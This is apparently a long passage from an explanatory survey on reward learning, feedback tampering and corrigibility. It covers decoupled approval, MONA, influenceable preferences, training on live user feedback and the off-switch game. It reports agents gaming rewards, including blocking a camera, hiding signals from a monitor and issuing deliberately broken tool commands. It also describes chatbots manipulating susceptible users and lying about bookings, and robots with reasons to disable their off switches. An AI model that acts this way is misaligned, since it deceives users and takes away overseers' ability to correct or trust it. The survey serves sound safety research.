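The standard agent's total reward is Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at time t and Θ_t (theta) is the reward function running at that time. The two current-reward agents replace Θ_t with Θ_k, the reward function in place when they choose, at time k. They gain nothing by installing one that gives higher rewards. But the agent that foresees changes to its reward function has an incentive to prevent correction, so that its later actions still serve its present goal. The agent that ignores changes has no such incentive. Its design borrows from earlier work on agents that accept interruption.

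These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption can fail if, for example, other people can inspect the reward function. The agent may then have an incentive to change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.

The direct learner depends on a correct human model, and a model that assumes Boltzmann choices does not describe feedback the agent has corrupted. The learner may also discard a good correction as uninformative, or press people too hard for information. A counterfactual agent may miss corrections that people would not have made under its default policy. For example, if that policy keeps a household robot in its dock, where it never breaks a lamp, the robot may ignore residents who object after it actually breaks one.

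An agent can also corrupt the reward function's input without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw input, but the reward function must then interpret those beliefs correctly.

### Does training in rounds avoid the problem?

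Developers can reply that learning a reward function and optimising for it usually happen at different stages, as Armstrong and colleagues note. Within each round, the reward model is fixed.

Suppose a robot can take an action that loses 1 point under the current reward model but leads people to give answers that raise its reward under the next model by 10 points. An agent in one continuing life counts both, for a total of −1 + 10 = 9, and takes the action. Training within a single round counts only the −1 and so discourages the action. An agent trained this way resembles, in this respect, the agent that ignores changes to its reward function, so the reply is a good one for the particular pathologies in the gridworld.

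Repeated rounds still reward a simpler, unplanned kind of influence. Suppose the robot happens to chirp on some trips, and people prefer those trips 60 per cent of the time although the chirp is worth nothing to them. With a β of 1, the next reward model gives a chirp about 0.4 points, and training then makes chirping more common. The same process can reinforce behaviour that changes what people want, as well as behaviour that changes what they report.

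The reply also depends on where a round ends. If people give feedback and engineers update the reward model in the middle of a long task, an algorithm that adds up rewards over the whole task can credit an early action with the higher rewards that a later reward model gives. The choice of algorithm may matter too. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming the best possible action comes next, tends to ignore future changes of goal. Some versions of SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next, may take them into account. Their theory covers agents that learn while deployed. They expect many of the results to carry over to separate phases in some form, but have not worked this out.

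Finally, a trained policy may plan in ways that its training algorithm does not. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward need not become a trained system's goal. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximising policy hold only under certain conditions, and if they always held, a person's own learning algorithm could force them to become a drug addict. The argument gives a reason to doubt that a policy will scheme for higher rewards in the next round. But it also weakens the reply, because the algorithm's short planning horizon then doesn't guarantee that the policy's is short too. A policy that had acquired a lasting goal and understood that people's answers would change that goal could have the same reason to avoid correction as the rock collector. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues on beliefs about graders did not test whether a model plans across rounds of training.

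### Asking about one action while taking another

*Decoupled approval* makes tampering unrewarding by separating the action a person judges from the action the agent takes. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, called the *query*. The rating covers the query's long-term value, so the algorithm can maximise the rating without adding up later rewards. The algorithm then changes the query's probability according to its rating.

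The observed rating is

d = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

where δ(s, k) (delta) is the person's true approval of query k in state s, and c(s′) is any distortion caused by the state s′ that the agent's real action led to. The crucial assumption is that the distortion is the same whatever the query.

Suppose a resident rates the robot on a tablet, giving 5 for going round the rug and 0 for bumping the tablet, but a bump adds 20 to whatever rating the tablet records. If the robot always gets a rating for what it just did, bumping gets 20 and going round gets 5. With decoupling, if the robot bumps the tablet on 10 per cent of steps, ratings for both actions rise by 2 points on average. Going round then gets 7 and bumping gets 2, which preserves the true difference of 5.

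Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback given to the agent, and the agent could push the blocks. A network trained earlier on the true reward stood in for the person.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
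| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback it cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Judging by the last row, agents disturb the blocks by accident in about 6 per cent of episodes, and the best decoupled agent did no worse. Much of the improvement came from replacing rewards with approval and optimising one step at a time, before decoupling was added. Approval agents without decoupling did not seek out the blocks, but tampered with them when they came across them on the way to the apples.

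The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

The assumption about distortion is strong, and Uesato and colleagues think it will often fail. If a robot gives the resident a speech in favor of crossing the rug, the speech may raise only the rating for crossing, and decoupling does not correct for that. People may also find it harder to judge an action the robot never takes. The approval in these tests was accurate by design, and the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

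### Planning only as far as the overseer can see

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the short-horizon idea for language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise the current reward plus discounted later rewards:

r_t + γ · r_{t+1} + γ² · r_{t+2} + …

MONA maximises only

r_t + A_t

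where A_t is an overseer's judgement, made without observing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to make long-term preparations, but only if the overseer understands why they help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but none to influence later ones. It would not give up 1 point now to make people's next answers more generous, unless the overseer approved of that.

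In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The first step earned a reward if the tests were correct, even if they covered very little. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. Models trained with MONA scored lower on this reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests, although both methods received the same feedback.

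In another, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and used this hidden signal to decide. Models trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the hidden signal as evasion of a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, but the monitor probably didn't cause it, because the model still hid the signal when they accidentally reversed the penalty. The model may have been reluctant to mention nationality from the start.

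Both tests had only two steps. In a longer gridworld task, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. Agents with long planning horizons blocked the camera with one of the two boxes and then pushed both in, while the MONA agent pushed in one. When the overseer's foresight was poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, though at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

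The protection disappears if approval depends on what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried rating each loan summary by giving it to a separate, frozen decision-maker and checking the decision. The model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the summary's tone, which influenced the decision-maker's decisions.

This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' argument for hindsight in their shopping study. Farquhar and colleagues argue that judging by outcomes is riskier for very capable systems, because it rewards plans that nobody understands. They would keep judging by foresight and find other ways to help people recognise bad individual actions. Which is better seems to depend on which error is more likely. A customer deceived by one answer benefits from judging later, but an agent that can control the outcome over many steps may have arranged what a later judge sees.

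MONA does not prevent bad behaviour that takes a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Chatbot training usually treats a whole response as one step already, so MONA adds no protection there against flattery or a convincing wrong answer. It can also rule out good plans whose value the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Because MONA can lose such plans, the researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct.

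## When feedback changes the people who give it

A robot could persuade a fussy resident to stop minding mud on the rugs. The resident would then honestly approve of a route they once rejected, and the learner would no longer have a single true reward to estimate. Asking whichever resident cares least about rugs does not cause this problem, because it leaves everyone's opinions unchanged.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which instruction the assistant should follow. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might instead soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly and is content.

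### A reward function that moves

Carroll and colleagues add a *cognitive state* θ (theta) to the usual model of reinforcement learning. It covers everything in a person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change the cognitive state as well as the outside world:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

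This is the probability that taking action a in situation s and cognitive state θ leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′. The paper calls the whole model a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*.

Each reward function can score any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. This matters because someone can object today to being manipulated next year, even if they would enjoy it by then. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

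In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Ordinary Bob scores the first action at −100 and the second at +10. If the system shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who scores the first at +100 and the second at −100. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to being ordinary Bob.

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible reward functions, where the change is permanent. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than any average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the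 change.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts as ordinary Bob. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers learn his reward function, the system will keep him one, and pull him back if his views start to change. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob will keep asking for conspiracy theories. Scoring by his final preferences is worse, because it favours changing him even if there is only one step.

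Current methods roughly resemble all three choices. Recommender systems that maximise clicks use the user's current preferences, while a reward model that engineers fit once and then freeze uses the initial ones. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to using final preferences, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have swayed them.

### One poet, three policies

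Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He will pursue this ambition only if his AI assistant encourages him, and if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

Suppose the assistant plans for five months. Ambitious Derek scores each month as a poet at +10, Derek the poet scores it at −10, and both score any other month at 0. Encouragement in one month makes him a poet in the next. Without encouragement, he gives up poetry and starts to long for it again.

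| Preferences that count | What the assistant does | Total by those preferences | Total as Derek feels it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Encourages him every month | +40 | −40 |
| Current | Never encourages him | 0 | 0 |
| Final | Encourages him for four months, then stops | +40 | −40 |

Using Derek's initial preferences traps him in a life he hates. Using his current preferences spares him this, but he never attempts what he most wants to do. Using his final preferences puts him through the same four miserable months, then lets him give up poetry early enough that he is ambitious by the end and approves of those months in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues think only the second policy, leaving him alone, is acceptable, but they present this as their own moral judgement and expect some readers to disagree.

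### Which preferences should count

Initial preferences have the advantage that the system has not yet had a chance to tamper with them, but people often seek help in order to change. If a man starts therapy believing that his unhealthy habits of thought are sound, a chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those habits.

One reason to use people's current preferences is that the person living through a moment should be the judge of it. Their final preferences can draw on experience, and people tend to refine what they want over time. But using either can reward a system for making people easier to please.

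The argument that changing Bob is justified because he gains more than he loses assumes that scores can be added up over time, and that a point means the same to ordinary Bob as to Bob the conspiracy theorist. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. One could also argue that Bob's preferences never changed and he only acquired false beliefs, so the system should serve what he would want if he were well informed. Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief should ideally not count as a change of reward. But existing methods cannot separate the two, and nobody can observe what Bob would want if he were perfectly informed.

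Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want to be nudged when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her case the same rewards and probabilities as Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and disapprove of the conspiracy theories, although others would call the nudge paternalistic. Any rule that considers only the rewards and probabilities must treat Bob and Diana alike, so it cannot satisfy someone who thinks their cases differ.

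A cautious alternative is to allow only policies that every reward function the person could come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing:

J_θ(π) ≥ J_θ(do nothing), for every θ

Here J_θ(π) is the policy's average total reward under R_θ. Among these policies, the system picks one that cannot be improved under one reward function without doing worse under another. This guarantees that the person is never worse off than without the system, whichever of their preferences they judge by. But for Bob and Diana, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including this one, and found that each either allowed harmful influence or was too cautious to be practical.

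Planning over a short horizon, as MONA does, rules out slow campaigns of persuasion, but some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click right away and loses the user's trust later, so a longer horizon can discourage clickbait while making slower kinds of influence worthwhile.

These are small invented examples in which the system knows every reward function and how it changes. They prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

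### What thumbs, clicks and edits measure

A person paid to compare two answers sees both and is asked to judge which is better. A user normally sees one answer, has something at stake, and may not respond at all. The user's choice set is also unclear, because the alternative might have been a better answer, a different product or giving up.

| Signal | What it records | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
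| Thumbs up or down | How a user who bothers to click feels at that moment | Flattery, or agreement with the user's opinion |
| Click or viewing time | What holds the user's attention | Habit or temptation |
| Keeping an edit | That the user did not undo a change | Not having checked it |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | That the user complained | A mistake earlier in the conversation |
| Continued use | That the user carried on | Dependence, or a problem that is still unsolved |

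*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how a team with a chatbot in public use tried two of these signals. It trained one model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and another to predict a thumbs-up. In a small study, both agreed closely with the team's ordinary reward model about which chatbots were better. They were still unsuitable as training rewards, for four reasons:

- Users often ignored an early clarifying question and rated the final answer, so the thumbs model preferred long answers to questions.
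- They often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict ratings by recognising the use and ignoring the quality.
- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier, and too little to the latest response.

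The team now uses these models only to provide additional scores when ranking candidate responses. They are a good example of reward models that predict well but fail under optimisation.

Users' written reactions contain more information than a click, but they are not easy to learn from either. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) took feedback from two collections of real chatbot conversations. Using what users said (such as a request for clarification) as well as whether they were pleased improved a model's performance on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer, more complex ones.

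### Training on live users

Some companies optimise for these signals anyway, because they are plentiful and easy to collect. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a team at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a "Love" reaction, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, Love reactions rose by 28 per cent. The team also encountered reward hacking and had to balance the objectives carefully. The rise shows that training can increase Love reactions, but not whether users were better off.

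In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described a faster version: training its coding agent Composer on live use. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, turns them into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. The rewards depend on signs such as whether the user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied message.

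In live comparisons, Cursor found that users kept the agent's edits 2.28 per cent more often and that dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are modest, and the company was training for these same signals, but a kept edit is better evidence of useful work than a compliment.

The agent also found ways to avoid bad rewards. On hard tasks, it learned to issue broken commands to its tools on purpose. AI Beat (2026) explains that Cursor had been filtering malformed outputs out of the training data, so a broken command could not be penalized. According to daily.dev, the agent also learned to ask unnecessary questions to put off making edits that could be rejected.

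The thumbs model in *CharacterFlywheel*, by contrast, undervalued clarifying questions. Whether a live signal encourages too many questions or too few seems to depend on which moments in the conversation produce a reward.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also over-represent the kind of user who clicks on them, according to a ZenML summary of an earlier discussion among Cursor's team. The team hoped that rewards based on what users did, such as keeping the code, would allow much longer training without reward hacking. The broken commands suggest that avoiding reward hacking also depends on which outcomes the company records.

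### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and repeatedly updated it on conversations that simulated users had rated. The algorithm, KTO, needs only single responses labelled good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Other language models played the users in four settings:

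| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A user who went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
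| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The original chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, apart from some of the advice on risky steps. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Having every user in the therapy setting reward bad advice is unrealistic, so the team reduced the share who did. They described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad advice, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on openly labelling the users as gullible.

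A chatbot can earn more reward by treating users differently. Suppose 2 per cent of users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for a warning, and everyone else does the reverse. A chatbot that always warns scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, while one that encourages the 2 per cent and warns everyone else scores 1. The gain is small, but nothing in the reward counts against it. There is less scope for this with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

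The team tried two main fixes. Adding standard safety data to the training helped little, even when it made up to 75 per cent of the total. Using a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter could detect harmful answers, but the chatbot still became harmful after training only on the borderline cases the filter let through.

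Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved its test scores but didn't make it much safer in the therapy setting, which could give developers false confidence. An AI judge that read responses to the training prompts could spot the more obvious harm, but it often missed the subtler kinds.

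The researchers also asked one trained model to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. It usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. This resembles a person rationalising what they already want to do, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The study's main weakness is that no real people took part, and the team chose settings where it expected trouble. The user changes substantially only in the smoking-style setting, where their later ratings depend on what the chatbot persuaded them to do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic. So the study is stronger evidence that a trained chatbot can find and exploit susceptible users than that it will learn to make users susceptible.

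### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

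The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings probably amplified the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The episode therefore supports the view that the ratings contributed, but not that they were the only cause.

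Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' feedback and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it shared a weakness with the new training reward. If people like flattery, they will give a flattering model more thumbs-up ratings, and it will look like an improvement.

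OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the user trial looks good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By the reasoning of Carroll and colleagues, giving weight to long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that users eventually tire of, but it could also reward a chatbot for changing users so that they stay satisfied.

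### Users who have to steer the system

Users can steer an algorithm by choosing what they respond to. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead they must plan for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a person's deliberate side decides whether to engage with an item, and their impulsive side decides for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximize engagement. What the person wants stays fixed during a session, but the time they spend is a poor guide to it.

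Suppose someone wants calm music while working, worth 10 points per step to them. Songs by a favourite singer are worth only 8 because they distract, but they hold the listener's attention for longer. If the listener accepts the singer's songs, they get 8 points at every step. If they refuse once, and this is enough to convince the algorithm, they get nothing now and 10 points at every later step. With a discount factor of γ, refusing is better if

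10γ / (1 − γ) > 8 / (1 − γ)

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali measures how far ahead a person looks by 1 / (1 − γ), so this listener has to look more than 5 steps ahead. In general, the threshold is

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value of what the person really wants and r(a) is the value of the tempting item. The closer the two values are, the more patience it takes. If the singer's songs were worth 9, the threshold would be 10 steps. A less patient user goes along with the algorithm.

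This threshold applies when enough other users really want the tempting item, so the algorithm needs strong evidence that this user is different. If people who share this user's wishes are common enough, even an impatient user can get what they want.

A small button for showing disinterest makes steering easier. Suppose that pressing it takes 1 point of effort, and that the singer's songs hold the listener's attention twice as long as calm music. The listener can then accept the singer's songs nearly half the time and make their wishes clear by pressing the button. The threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The button works because the listener presses it deliberately, while how long they listen depends partly on impulse.

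The result is purely theoretical. It assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly models their strategies. Someone who has begun to prefer the distracting songs would have no reason to press the button.

### What observation and intervention can reveal

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that a system that only watches a user's choices may never be able to tell whether they reflect what the user wants or a bias in how the user sees the results. In their simulation, a user repeatedly picks one of several options, sees a success or a failure, and updates their beliefs. The observer sees only the picks.

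Suppose an option succeeds 40 per cent of the time, but the user mistakes a third of its failures for successes. To the user, it seems to succeed 0.4 + 0.6 / 3 = 60 per cent of the time, so they will act just like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The paper proves that, for any fixed bias of this kind, the two users' choices have identical probabilities however long the observer watches. In simulations, every method of telling them apart did no better than chance.

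Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. The more the user trusts an option, the more of its failures they explain away. Such a user can get stuck on a worse option forever, whereas the mistakes of the learners that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied fade with experience. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

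An observer can expose this bias by making an option fail repeatedly, because a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. In simulations, the observer could reliably tell the two apart after 16 rounds if it also forced the user to keep picking the option, and after 27 if the user chose freely. The slower method put unbiased users through fewer failures, an average of 9.6 instead of 16.1.

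The test does not detect every bias. A user who overlooks some successes but always recognises failures will judge forced failures just as an unbiased user would. It is also unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching for long enough.

Even 16 failures in a row would drive many real users away. Biechy and colleagues say systems should never fabricate outcomes, and they recommend consenting participants, low stakes and real evidence against the user's belief. A user who persists may also be right, since someone with good reason to trust an option should not abandon it after failures the system arranged.

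## Corrections and shutdown as evidence about the reward

Someone who grabs a robot's arm or hits its off switch is usually objecting to what the robot is doing, whereas clicks and ratings can mean many things. This makes interventions useful evidence about the reward. People also use them to limit the damage when the learner has got the reward wrong. These two uses can conflict, because a robot that treats a stop as just more evidence might weigh it against the rest and carry on.

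### Learning from a push

Robot arms traditionally treat a push as a disturbance. They give way during the push and then return to the planned path, so someone who wants a mug carried lower has to hold the arm down the whole way. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, built an arm that uses the push to revise its reward estimate while it is still carrying the mug.

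Their reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the mug's height above the table. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the rest of its planned path ξ_R in the direction of the push. The result, ξ_H, is the path the person seems to want. The estimated weights θ̂ (theta-hat) then change to

θ̂ + α · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along a path and α sets the size of the change. The arm replans with the new weights and continues.

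Suppose the planned path has a total height of 10 and a length of 5, and the pushed path has a height of 4 and a length of 6. The arm starts with a weight of 0 on height and −1 on length, so it chooses the planned path, which scores −5, over the pushed path, which scores −6. With α = 0.1, one push changes the weights to −0.6 and −0.9. The planned path now scores −10.5 and the pushed path −7.8, so the arm stays low after the person lets go. The update also slightly reduces the penalty on length, which the person probably did not intend.

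Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the learning arm and a traditional one on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, carrying it low and steering it around a laptop. With the learning arm, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale of how well the robot understood them, they gave the learning arm an average of 5.1 and the traditional one 1.7, though they did not find the learning arm more predictable. The researchers chose the goal of each task and gave the arm the feature that mattered, so the study did not test whether designers can list the right features in advance.

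Later work improved how the arm interprets pushes. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) tries to reduce what the arm learns by accident from clumsy pushes. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that treating successive pushes as independent loses information, because people often need several pushes to fix one problem.

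### Pushes about something the robot cannot represent

A woman pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her body. The arm's reward function has no feature for distance from people, but her push also moves the arm nearer the table, so it learns to stay low. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, note that tracking uncertainty about the feature weights does not help here, because every candidate reward lacks the feature she cares about.

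Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to change the features the arm does know about. They calculate

β̂ = k / (2 · (‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u_H is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of joints the push can act on. Someone who wants the mug lower pushes down, so the two pushes are nearly equal and β̂ is high. Someone who pushes sideways lowers the mug only incidentally, and a much gentler downward push would have done the same. With seven joints, an actual push of squared size 10 gives a β̂ of 7 if the smallest push has squared size 9.5, but only 0.39 if it has squared size 1.

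The update then becomes

θ̂ + α · w · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

where w is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the push seems relevant to the known features. If w is 1, this is the original rule, and if w is 0, the arm learns nothing.

To test the measure, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one feature of a robot arm's movement, such as its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β̂ as if the arm's model included only some of the features. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature that the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the included ones noticeably, so a learner that treated every push as reliable would have learned things nobody meant to teach. In a further study with people and a real arm, the method reduced this unintended learning.

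*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to demonstrations. If no candidate reward explains what a person did, the robot can stop and ask, or discard the input and carry on. The method can fail when the robot has many candidate rewards, because one of them may explain the input fairly well by coincidence. The robot then mistakes a feature missing from its candidates for ordinary clumsiness by the person, and only a lot of varied input will reveal the error.

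A robot can reasonably learn nothing from a push that makes no sense, but if the person is pushing because of something the designers forgot, it should still move. An arm that gives way to pressure will move regardless of what it learns from the push. For an off switch, designers have to decide whether the robot should likewise shut down regardless of what it learns from the command.

### The off-switch game

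One proposal is to give a robot an incentive to obey by making it uncertain about the reward. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain how much the person values a certain action. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which has a value of 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

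Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits, a person who judges perfectly will allow the action when it is worth +4 and stop it when it is worth −5, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working, even though it expects the action to do some good.

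People make mistakes, however. If the robot gives the action a probability p of being good, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

p · 4 · (1 − e) − (1 − p) · 5 · e

With p = 0.6, this is 2.4 − 4.4e, which is above 0.4 as long as the person errs in less than about 45 per cent of cases. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
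|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 95% | 3.55 | 3.80 | 6% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the person judges perfectly, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the person never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates people's preferences from what they communicate. With a fallible person, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

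The incentive depends on the robot learning from the switch whether its action is good. A robot gains nothing by exposing itself to lightning, which would stop good and bad actions alike. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has a clear idea of what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

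Designers could make a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, which would strengthen its incentive to wait. But the robot would then make worse decisions, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### The dispute over deference

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a disagreement about this approach. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley favours machines that are uncertain about human preferences and learn them from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objects that this uncertainty will not keep a capable machine *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down.

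The objection, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, is that a machine can learn what people want without letting them switch it off. Suppose the person in the example errs in 10 per cent of cases, so waiting is worth 2.4 − 0.44 = 1.96. The robot could instead disable the switch, study the person until it knows the action's value, and then act only if the action is good. That is worth 2.4 minus the value lost by studying, so the robot prefers it if the loss is less than 0.44. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that pressing the switch is the only source of information in their game.

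Making people harder to learn from does not solve the problem. The machine defers because it expects people's decisions to reflect what they want, but the more closely those decisions reflect it, the more the machine can learn by watching.

The 2022 post also describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI may listen to people about the colour, because it is unsure which one they prefer, but it has no doubt about making paperclips.

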